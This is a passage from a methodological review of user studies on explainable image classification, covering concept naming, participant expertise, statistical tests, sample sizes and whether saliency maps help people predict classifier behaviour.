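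In this study, the rule favoured ACE most. On average, 29 people saw each concept as a candidate, and about 14 of them would have named a typical ACE concept, compared with about 20 for ConEx. One could correct for this by including all pairs of people who saw a concept and setting a pair's similarity to zero unless both people named it.

The published figures allow only a range for this corrected score. If $r$ is the share of recognisable concepts, the share of pairs in which both people recognised the concept is between $r^2$ and $r$. It is $r^2$ if every concept was equally recognisable, and $r$ if everyone recognised the same concepts and nobody recognised the others. Multiplying by the published similarity gives approximate scores:

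| Method | Published similarity | Similarity with unnamed concepts counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.41 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| MCD | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| ConEx | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

If all three methods are at the same end of their ranges, their order stays the same but the relative gaps widen. ConEx's published score is about 1.3 times ACE's, while its corrected score is 1.8 to 2.6 times ACE's. Giving a concept zero because somebody couldn't name it is harsh, but leaving it out ignores the failure.

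The study's sample count also has an error. The researchers write in both the main text and the appendix that they created ten random samples per category and method, "yielding a total of 300 distinct samples", but five categories and three methods make 150. The 58 participants gave 870 matching answers, so about six people answered each sample if there were 150, and about three if there were 300. In either case, all the results come from the same five categories.

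The p-values are difficult to interpret too. On each of the four measures, a larger gap between two methods has a higher p-value than a smaller one. For example, MCD's 13-point lead over ACE on recognition is not significant, while ConEx's 8-point lead over MCD is (p = 0.001). This can happen when a test uses the difference between each person's scores for two methods, if those differences vary much more for some pairs of methods than for others. But the paper doesn't report whether its t-tests were paired, or whether the unit of analysis was a person, a concept or an answer.

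### Finding the intruder in a learned dictionary

De Santis and colleagues tested LCBM, a classifier that learns concepts during training without labels for them. They compiled the training images that most strongly activated each concept into what they call a dictionary. They compared LCBM with BotCL, an earlier model of the same kind. Each of the 72 participants answered 18 questions, nine about each model.

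In the intruder questions, participants saw five images, exactly one of which did not belong. In the second type, they saw four images of one concept, such as corals, and chose which of several other images completed the set. The wrong options came from other concepts in the same dictionary. In both types, participants could also answer that they couldn't decide, which always counted as wrong. In the third type, they named a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

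Participants did better with LCBM on all three tasks. Their accuracy was up to 25 percentage points higher for finding intruders and up to 64 points higher for completing sets, and the similarity between the names they gave the concepts was up to 0.35 higher. These are maximum gains, so the typical gain was smaller. If the researchers divided the 18 questions evenly, each model had only three of each type, so one very easy set can strongly affect the result.

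Some of LCBM's concepts are also easy to recognise because they match the categories being classified, which makes them less useful as explanations. LCBM learned 15 concepts for the ten categories of CIFAR-10. One contains pictures of horses and another represents trucks, and both are CIFAR-10 categories. People would easily find an intruder among the trucks and agree on the name, so the truck concept would get top marks on all four tasks. But participants would only be recognising the whole object, and explaining the answer "truck" by the detection of a truck gives no information about which features the classifier used.

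Whole-object concepts explain more in the case of the handwritten digits. LCBM learned to classify digits as even or odd, and its ten concepts were the ten digits. Their names help explain the classification because a person would also identify the digit before deciding whether it was even. How much a recognisable concept explains therefore depends on the categories the classifier distinguishes.

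### Ratings with the name in view

Rao and colleagues asked people to judge concepts that already had names. They trained a sparse autoencoder on image features from CLIP, a vision-language model. These features usually mix several meanings. The autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses 1,024 of them as 8,192 units, only a few of which are active for any one image. The researchers automatically named each unit after the word with the closest CLIP vector, out of 20,000 common English words.

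The survey covered 15 of these units and nine of CLIP's original features, which a different program had named. For each one, participants saw twelve images, the four that activated it most strongly in each of three image collections, and the assigned word. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the images shared a concept and whether the word described it accurately, with a "Not Applicable" option for the second question. The researchers circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

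The autoencoder's units got higher consistency ratings than the original features, and their names were generally more accurate. In both groups, consistency fell as the match between unit and word weakened. Some units had consistent images but poor names, which Rao and colleagues attribute partly to the limited list of words. Using three image collections was a good precaution, because a theme found in all three is less likely to come from the peculiarities of one.

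However, participants could see the word while they judged consistency. Anyone who reads "window", the word used in one question, will look for windows and find them in many pictures of rooms, houses and cars, even if they would not have noticed a common theme on their own. A word that fits badly gives no such help and may distract participants. Seeing the word could therefore have caused part of the link between well-matched words and high consistency ratings. Asking for the rating before showing the word would prevent the word from influencing it.

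The instructions may have had a similar effect. Participants saw worked examples before they started. In one, the word was "yellow", all the images were yellow, and participants read that both ratings should be high. In another, the word was "Specified", the images had no apparent common concept, and participants read that they should expect a low consistency rating. Such examples help people use the scale in the same way, but also teach them to associate an odd word with a low rating for the images.

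Benou and Riklin Raviv asked 25 people similar questions about SALF-CBM, a concept bottleneck model that also shows where in an image each concept appears. Participants saw the five images that activated each unit most strongly and separately rated consistency and the accuracy of the name. The study compared 20 units from SALF-CBM with 20 from an ordinary network, and SALF-CBM scored significantly higher on both ratings.

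The comparison favours SALF-CBM because the researchers chose the names first and trained each unit to match one. The ordinary network's units had no such training, and a program named them afterwards. The result shows that the training worked, which was the purpose of the study, but not that people would have found the right names themselves. Five images are also more likely than twelve to have something in common by chance.

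Ratings are even harder to interpret without a comparison. Elisha and colleagues also had people rate ConEx's concepts for ten categories on a ten-point scale. The average scores were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the category. They collected no ratings for ACE, MCD or a human-written list of attributes, so it is unclear whether 8.3 is high for this kind of question.

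### When do two names agree?

Free-text names avoid the problem of showing participants the answer, but researchers then have to decide which names count as the same. Suppose ten people name the striped patches. Four write "stripes", two write "striped fur", one writes "lines" and three write "zebra". The ten people form 45 pairs, and the share of pairs that agree depends on the rule:

| Rule | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
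|---|---|---|
| Identical words only | 10 | 22% |
| "Stripes", "striped fur" and "lines" count as the same | 24 | 53% |
| "Zebra" also counts as the same | 45 | 100% |

The second rule is reasonable, but the third obscures a real disagreement. Someone who thinks the concept is "stripes" would expect the classifier to respond to a striped awning, but someone who thinks it is "zebra" would not.

Word vectors avoid a strict choice by giving related words partial credit, but related words don't always mean the same thing. GloVe learns from which words tend to appear near each other, so "black" and "white" are likely to have similar vectors. One of LCBM's concepts for CIFAR-10 shows things on dark backgrounds and another shows animals on light ones. If half the participants named a concept "dark background" and the other half "light background", a vector-based score could be high even though their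 answers were opposites.

Studies need a rule for scoring answers such as "no pattern". De Santis and colleagues compared names using a program that turns whole phrases into vectors, but they don't say whether they left out "no pattern". If they kept it, two such answers would get the maximum similarity of 1, even though neither person understood the concept. This would favour the model with the more confusing concepts, so it could have reduced LCBM's lead but is unlikely to have created it.

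A safer approach is to have two people sort the names into groups without knowing which explanation method each name came from, and to report how often their groupings agree. This takes longer but is manageable with a few hundred short names. Researchers can then publish the names so that others can group them by a different rule.

A different problem is that accuracy ratings reward names that are too broad to tell concepts apart. In one example from Rao and colleagues, the naming program called two units "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. The name is accurate for both units, so a rater should give it a high score each time. "Animal" would be accurate for almost any set of animal pictures.

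When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the program's word list, it chose these more specific names. When they removed "bridge", it chose "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Raters would probably call "lisbon" a poor name for pictures of suspension bridges, yet it distinguishes the two units better than "bridges" does.

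Comparing names across concepts, as in the ConEx study, detects some names that are too general. If everyone calls three different concepts "fur", the names match perfectly both within and across those concepts, so the difference between the two similarity scores is zero. A more direct test would give the names to a second group of people and ask them to pick the matching set of images from several similar ones. If the sets showed different kinds of bridge, people could pick the right one from the name "suspension bridge" but would have to guess from "bridge".

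### When everyone agrees on the wrong name

Agreement between people shows only that they interpret the images the same way. They may all name a feature that the images happen to share but that has little to do with what activates the concept.

LCBM's concept of animals on light backgrounds seems to depend more on the light background than on the animals. De Santis and colleagues show an explanation for a photograph of a truck in which the same concept is active and responds to the pale sky. Yet most people who saw the concept's images would probably name it "animals". Participants in an intruder task could make the same mistake, because a truck against a white wall would look like the intruder even though it may fit the concept well.

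This can happen because researchers usually show only the images that activate a concept most strongly. In another of LCBM's tasks, the classifier adds two handwritten digits shown in the same image. One of its concepts stands for the digit 9, but the images that activate it most strongly all contain two nines. Someone who saw only those images could reasonably name the concept "double nine", which would be misleading. Adding images that activate the concept only moderately would help people notice the mistake.

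Feature visualisation generates an image instead of selecting photographs. It usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen unit in the network responds strongly. The results often contain repeated patterns and strange colours that people can't identify. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust the image so that the network's internal responses to it resemble its responses to real photographs. They report that this produced more understandable images than earlier techniques on several measures, including a user study.

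VITAL also addresses the problem of features that merely occur together. A unit that detects part of an animal's face may often be active in photographs with grass, because many animals in the training images stand on grass. People who saw only the photographs could name the unit "grass" or "animals outdoors". VITAL therefore gives more weight to internal responses that contributed to the unit's activation. In one example, both an animal's ears and the background produced strong responses in an earlier layer, but only the ears were relevant to the unit being visualised.

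Making the images more realistic has a drawback for naming tests. When VITAL visualises the unit for a whole category, such as "candle", it uses real photographs of candles as its reference, which may be part of the reason people recognise a candle in the result. Görgün and colleagues raise a similar objection to techniques that rely on a separate image generator, since it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network under study. The risk is smaller with VITAL because it compares responses within the same network, but a recognisable picture still doesn't prove that the unit depends on everything in it.

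Researchers can check a name by testing separately the features that people might have confused. For the unit that people call "grass", they could measure how strongly it responds to photographs of animals indoors and of lawns without animals. If it responds to the animals but not to the lawns, "grass" is the wrong name, even if every participant chose it.

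## Who takes part and how expertise is recorded

The conclusions researchers can draw from a survey depend on who answered it, because almost anyone can judge whether a visual explanation marks a zebra's stripes, but few people can judge whether it marks the diseased part of a retina. Researchers mostly recruit participants from paid online platforms, universities, small teams of trained annotators, or people who do the task for a living.

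### Crowds, campuses and annotators

Researchers can recruit many participants quickly through paid platforms. Jeyakumar and colleagues gathered answers from 455 Mechanical Turk workers across four surveys, and describe the results as the preferences of the average non-technical user. A sample like this can show what appeals to people who neither build classifiers nor depend on them. However, in their account of the surveys, they don't mention asking about the workers' jobs or technical knowledge, so some may have been programmers.

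University students and staff are easy to recruit and used to unfamiliar tasks. The 148 respondents to Frackowiak's animal survey, which Stefanowski describes, were students and research staff. Their answers can show which explanations educated adults prefer for familiar animals, but they are probably far more likely than the general public to know about machine learning.

Recruiting through social media doesn't necessarily widen the range of participants much. For *Found in Translation* (2025), Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues advertised a survey on one researcher's Instagram account, a Reddit forum for survey volunteers, and the mailing lists of university laboratories. Of the 61 respondents, 72% were aged 25 to 34 and 55% had a master's degree. The researchers acknowledge a possible "bubble" effect, since many participants resembled them in age and background.

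Studies with trained annotators use only a few, but each annotator judges many explanations by a written rule. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026), an ophthalmologist and an AI specialist each scored 100 saliency maps of retinal scans from each of twelve methods. They marked a map down if it strayed outside the layers of the retina or was too diffuse. This kind of evaluation can show which methods meet a stated standard, but two people can't show what ophthalmologists in general prefer.

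### People who do the task for a living

Rabethge and Bentler (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Picture-Based Explanations*, studied a classifier that sorts laundry by type and wash colour. Their 32 participants each saw 20 of its decisions and rated how the information shown affected their confidence, from 1 (strongly weakens) to 5 (strongly strengthens). Eighteen saw a heatmap with each decision, and the other 14 saw only the classifier's answer and a certainty figure.

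Average confidence was almost the same with heatmaps (2.93) as without (2.86). But among participants who saw heatmaps, confidence averaged 3.64 when the researchers considered the map plausible, such as one tracing a pair of trousers, and 2.22 when they considered it implausible, such as one marking the conveyor belt.

Half of the participants worked for laundries and half for a company that builds laundry-sorting systems, although the abstract describes them as employees of laundries. The paper doesn't separate the two groups' answers, so the result applies to people in the laundry business broadly rather than specifically to those who sort the clothes.

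The difference could matter because knowing the work can change what counts as a good explanation. Rabethge and Bentler give the example of a supermarket chain whose sweaters always have the same colour. A map that marks the chain's logo looks like a poor explanation of a colour, but someone who handles those sweaters every day would know that the logo is a reliable clue as long as the chain doesn't change its colours.

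Among professionals, clinicians take part most often in the studies considered here. An early example is *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis* (Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues, 2021). The first author's thesis, *Explainable AI for retinal OCT diagnosis* (Brar, 2021), reports that a panel of 14 clinicians rated each method's heatmaps of retinal scans and gave reasons for their preferences. It concludes that the choice of method should take experts' preferences into account.

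After their screening stage, Maliagkani and colleagues asked 21 ophthalmologists to rate, from 0 to 4, how well the regions highlighted by the three remaining methods fitted the classifier's diagnosis on ten scans. The researchers' own method, TRAST, averaged 2.49, compared with 1.67 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.41 for a hybrid method. The ophthalmologists did not know that one of the methods was new.

Maliagkani and colleagues interpret these ratings as evidence of what looks medically sensible to eye doctors, and the ratings support that claim. They are not evidence of faithfulness, and TRAST does not use the score for the predicted disease. It marks the parts of a scan that the network represents most differently from the scan as a whole.

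Results from one group of clinicians may not apply to another. The ophthalmologists preferred TRAST even though its maps were broader than those of Grad-CAM++. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged maps for a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five of the seven fully distrusted the model.

The word "physician" can also cover people with very different skills. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 "physicians" to rate explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. About five were medical students, and about four worked in radiology. On average, the group found a diagnosis with a heatmap harder to understand than one with no explanation (2.73 versus 3.24 out of 5), while a box around the diseased area scored 3.67. These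 ratings provide useful evidence about doctors who sometimes look at X-rays, but little about radiologists.

### Four kinds of expertise

A participant can be an expert in the subject of the images, in machine learning, in explanation methods, or in looking at pictures, and someone with one kind of expertise may lack another. In Wagner and Schlippe's study, most participants were qualified doctors, but 63% disagreed that they had experience with AI-based diagnosis. The students who ranked ShapBPT's maps knew machine learning but had no deep knowledge of explanation methods.

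| Expertise | How surveys ask about it | What a short test could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the images | Job, specialty, years of practice | Which disease does this scan show? |
| Machine learning | Professional background, or a self-rating from "no knowledge" to "expert" | Why might a classifier do well on its training images and badly on new ones? |
| Explanation methods | Whether the person has heard of them, could explain them or has used them | Does a red flank on a map prove that the classifier detected stripes? |
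| Looking at pictures | Experience of taking good photographs, or training in art history | What differs between these two nearly identical photographs? |

Job titles and years of practice are easier to verify than self-ratings, but they measure expertise only indirectly. A surgeon with 20 years of experience may rarely interpret an X-ray without a radiologist's report. Maliagkani and colleagues used categories that fit the task more closely. They recruited seven retina specialists, seven general ophthalmologists and seven residents, who were still in training.

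Self-ratings depend on whom people compare themselves with. In the survey by Doh and colleagues, 12% called themselves AI experts and another 20% "very knowledgeable". Someone on an AI laboratory's mailing list and an Instagram user who has read a few articles might both choose "moderate" if they compare themselves with their own colleagues or friends. The question about explainable AI had more concrete options. For example, 15% said they understood it well enough to explain it to others, which is a clearer claim but still unverified.

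A short test measures what participants can do, regardless of how modest or confident they are. In the laundry study, a few participants struggled to interpret the heatmaps, and some objected that they couldn't see an item's colour in them. They hadn't understood that the map showed which part of the picture the classifier had relied on, and that they should judge whether that part made sense. Rabethge and Bentler had kept the introduction brief to capture intuitive reactions. One practice question, such as which part of the picture a map marks as important, would have identified these participants.

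Testing participants' expertise also has drawbacks. Three or four questions cover very little of a subject, and asking whether a flank coloured red on a map proves anything may make participants more sceptical of the maps that follow. Asking this at the end avoids the problem, but by then the survey may have taught them the answer.

### Where expertise changed the answer

Frackowiak asked respondents about their age, education, familiarity with AI, familiarity with explanation methods, and experience of taking good photographs. According to Stefanowski, only familiarity with explanation methods made a significant difference. Respondents who were familiar with these methods preferred ProtoPNet more strongly, while those who weren't preferred ACE.

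If "preferred" means that a method received more points, experienced respondents favored ProtoPNet over ACE by more than its overall lead of 282 points, and the other respondents favored ACE. The survey's winner would then depend on how many experienced people took part. ACE might have come first in a survey of the general public, most of whom have never used an explanation method.

The reason for the difference is unclear. Experienced respondents may have recognised ProtoPNet's regions despite the uniform drawing style, or learned to value compact ones. The difference could also be due to chance, since testing five independent background questions carries about a 23% risk of at least one false positive. Stefanowski doesn't give the group sizes or the test used.

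Doh and colleagues studied explanations for face verification, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. The explanations coloured parts of the face according to how similar the program found them. Participants chose between three ways of dividing the face: 13 broad parts, 13 parts with some split into left and right, or 30 small parts. Both technical and non-technical participants most often chose the 30 small parts, but the preference was stronger among non-technical participants (61%, compared with 35%).

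Non-technical participants chose the most detailed division more often than technical participants did, and the simplest one less often (11% versus 26%). The researchers nevertheless conclude that technical users appreciate detail while non-technical users favour simplicity.

On another question in the same survey, participants compared three texts, each written by a different language model to put the explanation into words. Background made almost no difference, as 43% of technical and 44% of non-technical participants preferred the same model's text.

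Maliagkani and colleagues found no significant difference between retina specialists, general ophthalmologists and residents in their scores for any of the three methods. All three groups put TRAST first. The two reviewers in the screening stage also ranked the twelve methods similarly, with a correlation of 0.76, but the AI specialist ranked a map of the network's "attention" third, while the ophthalmologist ranked it seventh. Because there was only one reviewer from each field, this difference may reflect personal taste rather than expertise.

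### Testing a difference between groups

Suppose that 50 experts and 50 novices each choose between maps A and B, and that 70% of the experts and 60% of the novices choose A. Tested separately against an even split, the experts' preference is statistically significant and the novices' is not. It is tempting to conclude that expertise matters, but neither test compares the groups. The right test divides the difference between them by its standard error:

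$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.05, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The difference is 10 points with a margin of error of about 19, so the experts could easily be no more likely than the novices to prefer A.

This is a simple test for an interaction, which here means that the effect of the method depends on the group. With ratings, it is especially important to distinguish an interaction from an overall difference between groups, because one group may be stricter about everything. If residents gave every map one point less than specialists did, the groups' ratings would differ but their preferences would not. Maliagkani and colleagues compared the groups' scores for each method separately. A more direct test would subtract each person's Grad-CAM++ score from their TRAST score and compare those differences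 between the groups.

The test gives a borderline result for the face-verification survey. The 61 participants included about 25 technical and 36 non-technical people, so the 26-point gap has a margin of error of about 25 points. Fewer people seem to have answered, because the published percentages for the technical group (35%, 30% and 26%) are impossible with 25 answers but fit 23. The percentages for the non-technical group fit either 36 or 18 answers. If only 18 answered, the margin grows to about 30 points and the difference is no longer significant.

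Comparisons between small groups can miss large differences. If seven retina specialists and seven residents each chose between two maps, the margin of error on the gap between the groups could be as large as 52 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" would rule out very little. Uneven group sizes also widen the margin. For a two-way choice, it would be about 16 points if Frackowiak's 148 respondents had split evenly by experience, but about 24 if only 20 had been experienced.

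### Removing careless answers

Jeyakumar and colleagues used two rules to exclude automated accounts and people who click through paid surveys without looking. They removed anyone who finished in less than a minimum time, based on how long it takes to read the survey quickly. They also added a validation question to each item, which asked whether the participant agreed with the classifier's prediction, and removed people who got 20% of these questions wrong. That left 4,970 responses from 455 people. The paper does not give the number of people excluded.

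The validation question catches random clicking well. In the image survey, 20% of the 15 questions is three, and a person who guesses at random has less than a 1% chance of getting fewer than three wrong. But someone who agrees with every prediction without looking would have about a 73% chance of passing, provided they took long enough, because the image classifier was right about 88% of the time.

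Participants who choose at random pull every selection rate towards 50%. If a share $c$ of the answers is random and attentive participants choose a method at rate $p$, the observed rate is $(1-c)p + c/2$. With 10% random answers, a true rate of 90% becomes 86%. If the validation questions included equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, people could not pass by always agreeing.

Exclusion rules can also remove participants who try but find the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs hard to make out, and such people could well be among an explanation's future users. For the heart traces, which few lay people can read, Jeyakumar and colleagues supplied the true label and asked only whether the prediction matched it. A correct answer shows that a participant was paying attention, but not that they understood the trace.

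Researchers should fix the rules for excluding participants before seeing the results, so that they can't choose whichever rule favours their method. They should also report how many people each rule removed and whether the ranking changes when those people are included.

### Pay, consent and ethics review

Jeyakumar and colleagues paid participants 15 dollars an hour, while Rabethge and Bentler gave their volunteers sweets and USB sticks. Fair pay matters for the participants and also for the quality of their answers, because someone who earns very little per survey has good reason to rush.

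Before a study starts, participants should learn what they will do, how long it will take, what happens to their answers, and that they can stop. Recruiting through an employer requires extra care because a laundry worker, for example, might feel unable to refuse or worry that a manager will see a low rating of a system the company wants to buy.

An ethics board approved all the user studies in *SketchXplain*, including one on skin lesions. The ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, certified the surveys by Jeyakumar and colleagues as exempt from review under a US federal category for low-risk surveys.

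A study can also affect the people whose images it shows. Example-based explanations display training images, and Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that these can expose personal information. In a survey about medical scans, each participant might see scans from several patients who never agreed to their use in the survey.

### How many people a two-way choice needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether people prefer map A to map B. They expect 60% to choose A, and want an 80% chance of detecting that preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If every answer comes from a different person, the number they need is approximately

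$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the expected share. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $p = 0.6$, the top of the fraction is 1.392 and the bottom is 0.1, so $n$ is 194.

The researchers need fewer people if each person answers 15 questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, the factor of 3.8 calculated earlier applies, so they need about 737 answers, which 50 people can provide.

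| Expected share choosing A | People needed, one answer each | People needed, 15 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 782 | 199 |
| 60% | 194 | 50 |
| 65% | 85 | 22 |
| 70% | 47 | 12 |

The smallest figures are optimistic, because the formula is only approximate for so few people and the correlation is a guess. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the researchers would need 104 people instead of 50. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but not below 39 if the correlation is 0.2. All these figures assume that the conclusion is only about the photographs in the survey.

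Researchers who expect to exclude 10% of participants would need to recruit 56 to keep 50. At 15 dollars an hour, a ten-minute survey of 56 people would cost 140 dollars before platform fees. Comparing experts with novices takes far more people. To detect a gap between 60% in one group and 50% in the other, researchers would need about 385 people per group if each person gives one answer, or 98 per group if each gives 15.

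Studies can realistically recruit such numbers on a paid platform, but rarely among specialists. Wagner and Schlippe cite a review of medical studies that averaged 8.3 participants, with a maximum of 21. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes one survey of 39 physicians and 38 radiologists and another of only 10 radiologists. Some researchers make up for a small panel by showing it many pictures. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed Grad-CAM maps for 912 scans. Reviewing that many scans can show how the maps vary from case to case, but three reviewers are too few to measure how much radiologists disagree.

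If eight specialists each state one overall preference, the result is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test only if all eight choose the same map. A seven-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.07.

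## Whether preferred explanations help people predict the classifier

When people prefer one explanation method to another, it is tempting to conclude that it also helps them understand the classifier. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. People prefer explanation A to explanation B.
2. People prefer the explanation they understand better.
3. Understanding a classifier means being able to predict what it will do.
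4. Therefore A gives people a better understanding of the classifier than B.

In the second step, "understand" refers to the explanation, but in the third it refers to the classifier. A viewer can see that a map marks a husky's face and still be wrong about a classifier that used the snow. The argument therefore requires people to prefer the explanation that teaches them more about the classifier. Researchers can test this by measuring, for the same explanation methods, how much people like the explanations and how well people predict the classifier's answers after seeing them. To test the third step, they can check whether people who know what a classifier relies on can also predict its answers.

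### Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation

In 2025, Kares and colleagues measured both how much people liked explanations and how well they could predict the classifier with them. They compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, which traces a category's score back through the network to the pixels, keeping only positive influences. Its maps look like drawings of edges. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the hypothesis that people would like Guided Backpropagation best and perform best with it. They later replaced this hypothesis with open questions.

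The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, recruited on the paid platform Prolific. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Anyone who failed the comprehension questions twice had to leave. The paper gives the final sample as 168 in one place and 166 in others.

Each participant saw only one kind of map and completed 12 rounds, each about a different ImageNet category. In each round, they looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of that category's images the classifier would get right. They then marked which of six more photographs they expected it to classify correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5. The researchers also calculated seven mathematical metrics for the maps.

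| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanations | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Metrics on which the method scored best | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than both other groups, and predicted its behaviour on single photographs significantly better than LIME users. Kares and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of measure give different results, with no clear best method in the ratings, Grad-CAM best on prediction and Guided Backpropagation best on the metrics.

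It is not certain that satisfaction ratings and prediction disagree, because Grad-CAM also had the highest average satisfaction. Relative to the spread between participants, its lead over LIME was roughly three times as large for estimating accuracy as for satisfaction, but the researchers didn't test whether the two leads differ significantly. A more direct test would be to check whether the more satisfied participants within each group also predicted better.

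The ratings also came from people who had never seen the alternatives. Someone who has only used LIME can be satisfied with it and still prefer Grad-CAM in a direct comparison. Kares and colleagues cite an earlier study by Khadivpour and others in which participants ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME. If that preference is reliable, then of these two methods, people prefer the one that better helps them predict the classifier.

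Grad-CAM's advantage in prediction may come partly from how its maps are displayed. Participants could see the photograph clearly behind the Grad-CAM maps, faintly behind the LIME maps and not at all behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. The researchers placed the original photograph above every map to reduce the effect of this difference, but Grad-CAM users still had to do less matching between map and photograph.

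The metrics predicted performance poorly. The researchers tested each of the seven metrics in each of the three groups, and 12 of these 21 tests showed a significant association with how well people estimated accuracy. Only five of those associations were in the expected direction, and even these are uncertain because each group saw only 12 categories. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, so one unusually easy category could make a metric look important.

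All three groups saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the maps helped. The error rates of 37% to 40% are not encouraging. If the classifier got three quarters of the photographs right, someone who marked every one "correct" would have been wrong only 25% of the time.

### With maps and without them

An earlier experiment included the missing comparison. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. Half also saw LRP maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph whose result they had to predict.

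Participants who saw maps predicted the network's results correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer out of 14. The maps did not make people more confident. Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy, predicting a correct result in 67% of cases, although it was correct on only 43% of the photographs the researchers had chosen.

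The paper's results and conclusion give different accuracy figures for the photographs that the network got wrong. The figures fit together exactly if those in the conclusion describe only the 32 participants who saw maps. In that case, the share of correct predictions was:

| What the network did | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the animal | 79% | 80% |
| Missed the animal | 30% | 44% |
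| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 45% | 49% |

On this reading, the maps helped mainly with the four photographs in which the network missed the animal, raising participants' accuracy by about 14 points. They raised it by about five points when the network detected an animal that wasn't there, and hardly at all when it recognised the animal. People without maps mostly assumed that the network would find a cat or horse they could see themselves, and the maps may have helped those who saw them anticipate some of its failures. This is only a possibility, because Alqaraawi and colleagues did not design the study to compare types of outcome.

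Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant went through three rounds of training and testing. In training, they saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, one kind of saliency map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map that simply displayed the predicted category would let participants predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

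One group trained without maps. Another saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, made without the classifier, in case any coloured overlay made people pay closer attention. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
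| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first task used a classifier that relied on the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built. Grad-CAM raised participants' average accuracy in predicting the classifier from about 62% to 82%, so a map can make a classifier much easier to predict even if it looks wrong to someone who expects it to highlight the animal's muzzle. In the second task, the classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and three gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) helped significantly. In the third task, the classifier often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and none of the maps helped.

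The best method depends on the task. Grad-CAM scored highest for huskies and wolves but lowest for foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map fails when the marked regions of both categories look alike. A map may show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their length, shape or colour. Across methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the marked regions were more similar.

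The students surveyed by Bordt and colleagues strongly preferred Input × Gradient to the plain gradient. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, Input × Gradient helped people predict the classifier no better than the plain gradient did on huskies and wolves, and slightly less well on the other two tasks. This is only a rough comparison, because the two teams used different images and networks, and the students judged only which map highlighted the object better.

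Colin and colleagues warn that liking an explanation doesn't make someone better at predicting the classifier. They didn't ask participants which maps they liked, so their experiment doesn't test that claim directly.

### Knowing what the classifier uses

People can know something about what a classifier uses without being able to predict it, though the third step equates understanding a classifier with predicting it. Alqaraawi and colleagues also asked participants which features they thought the network responded to. Those who saw maps more often named features that a map can mark, such as a horse's legs, tail or outline, and mentioned background and colour less often, but their predictions improved only slightly.

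The researchers explain that a map doesn't show how much the score would fall if a feature were missing, or how several features combine. A person may correctly learn that legs matter and still not know whether the network will recognise a horse standing behind a fence. Maps also can't mark general properties such as brightness or contrast, and may draw attention away from them.

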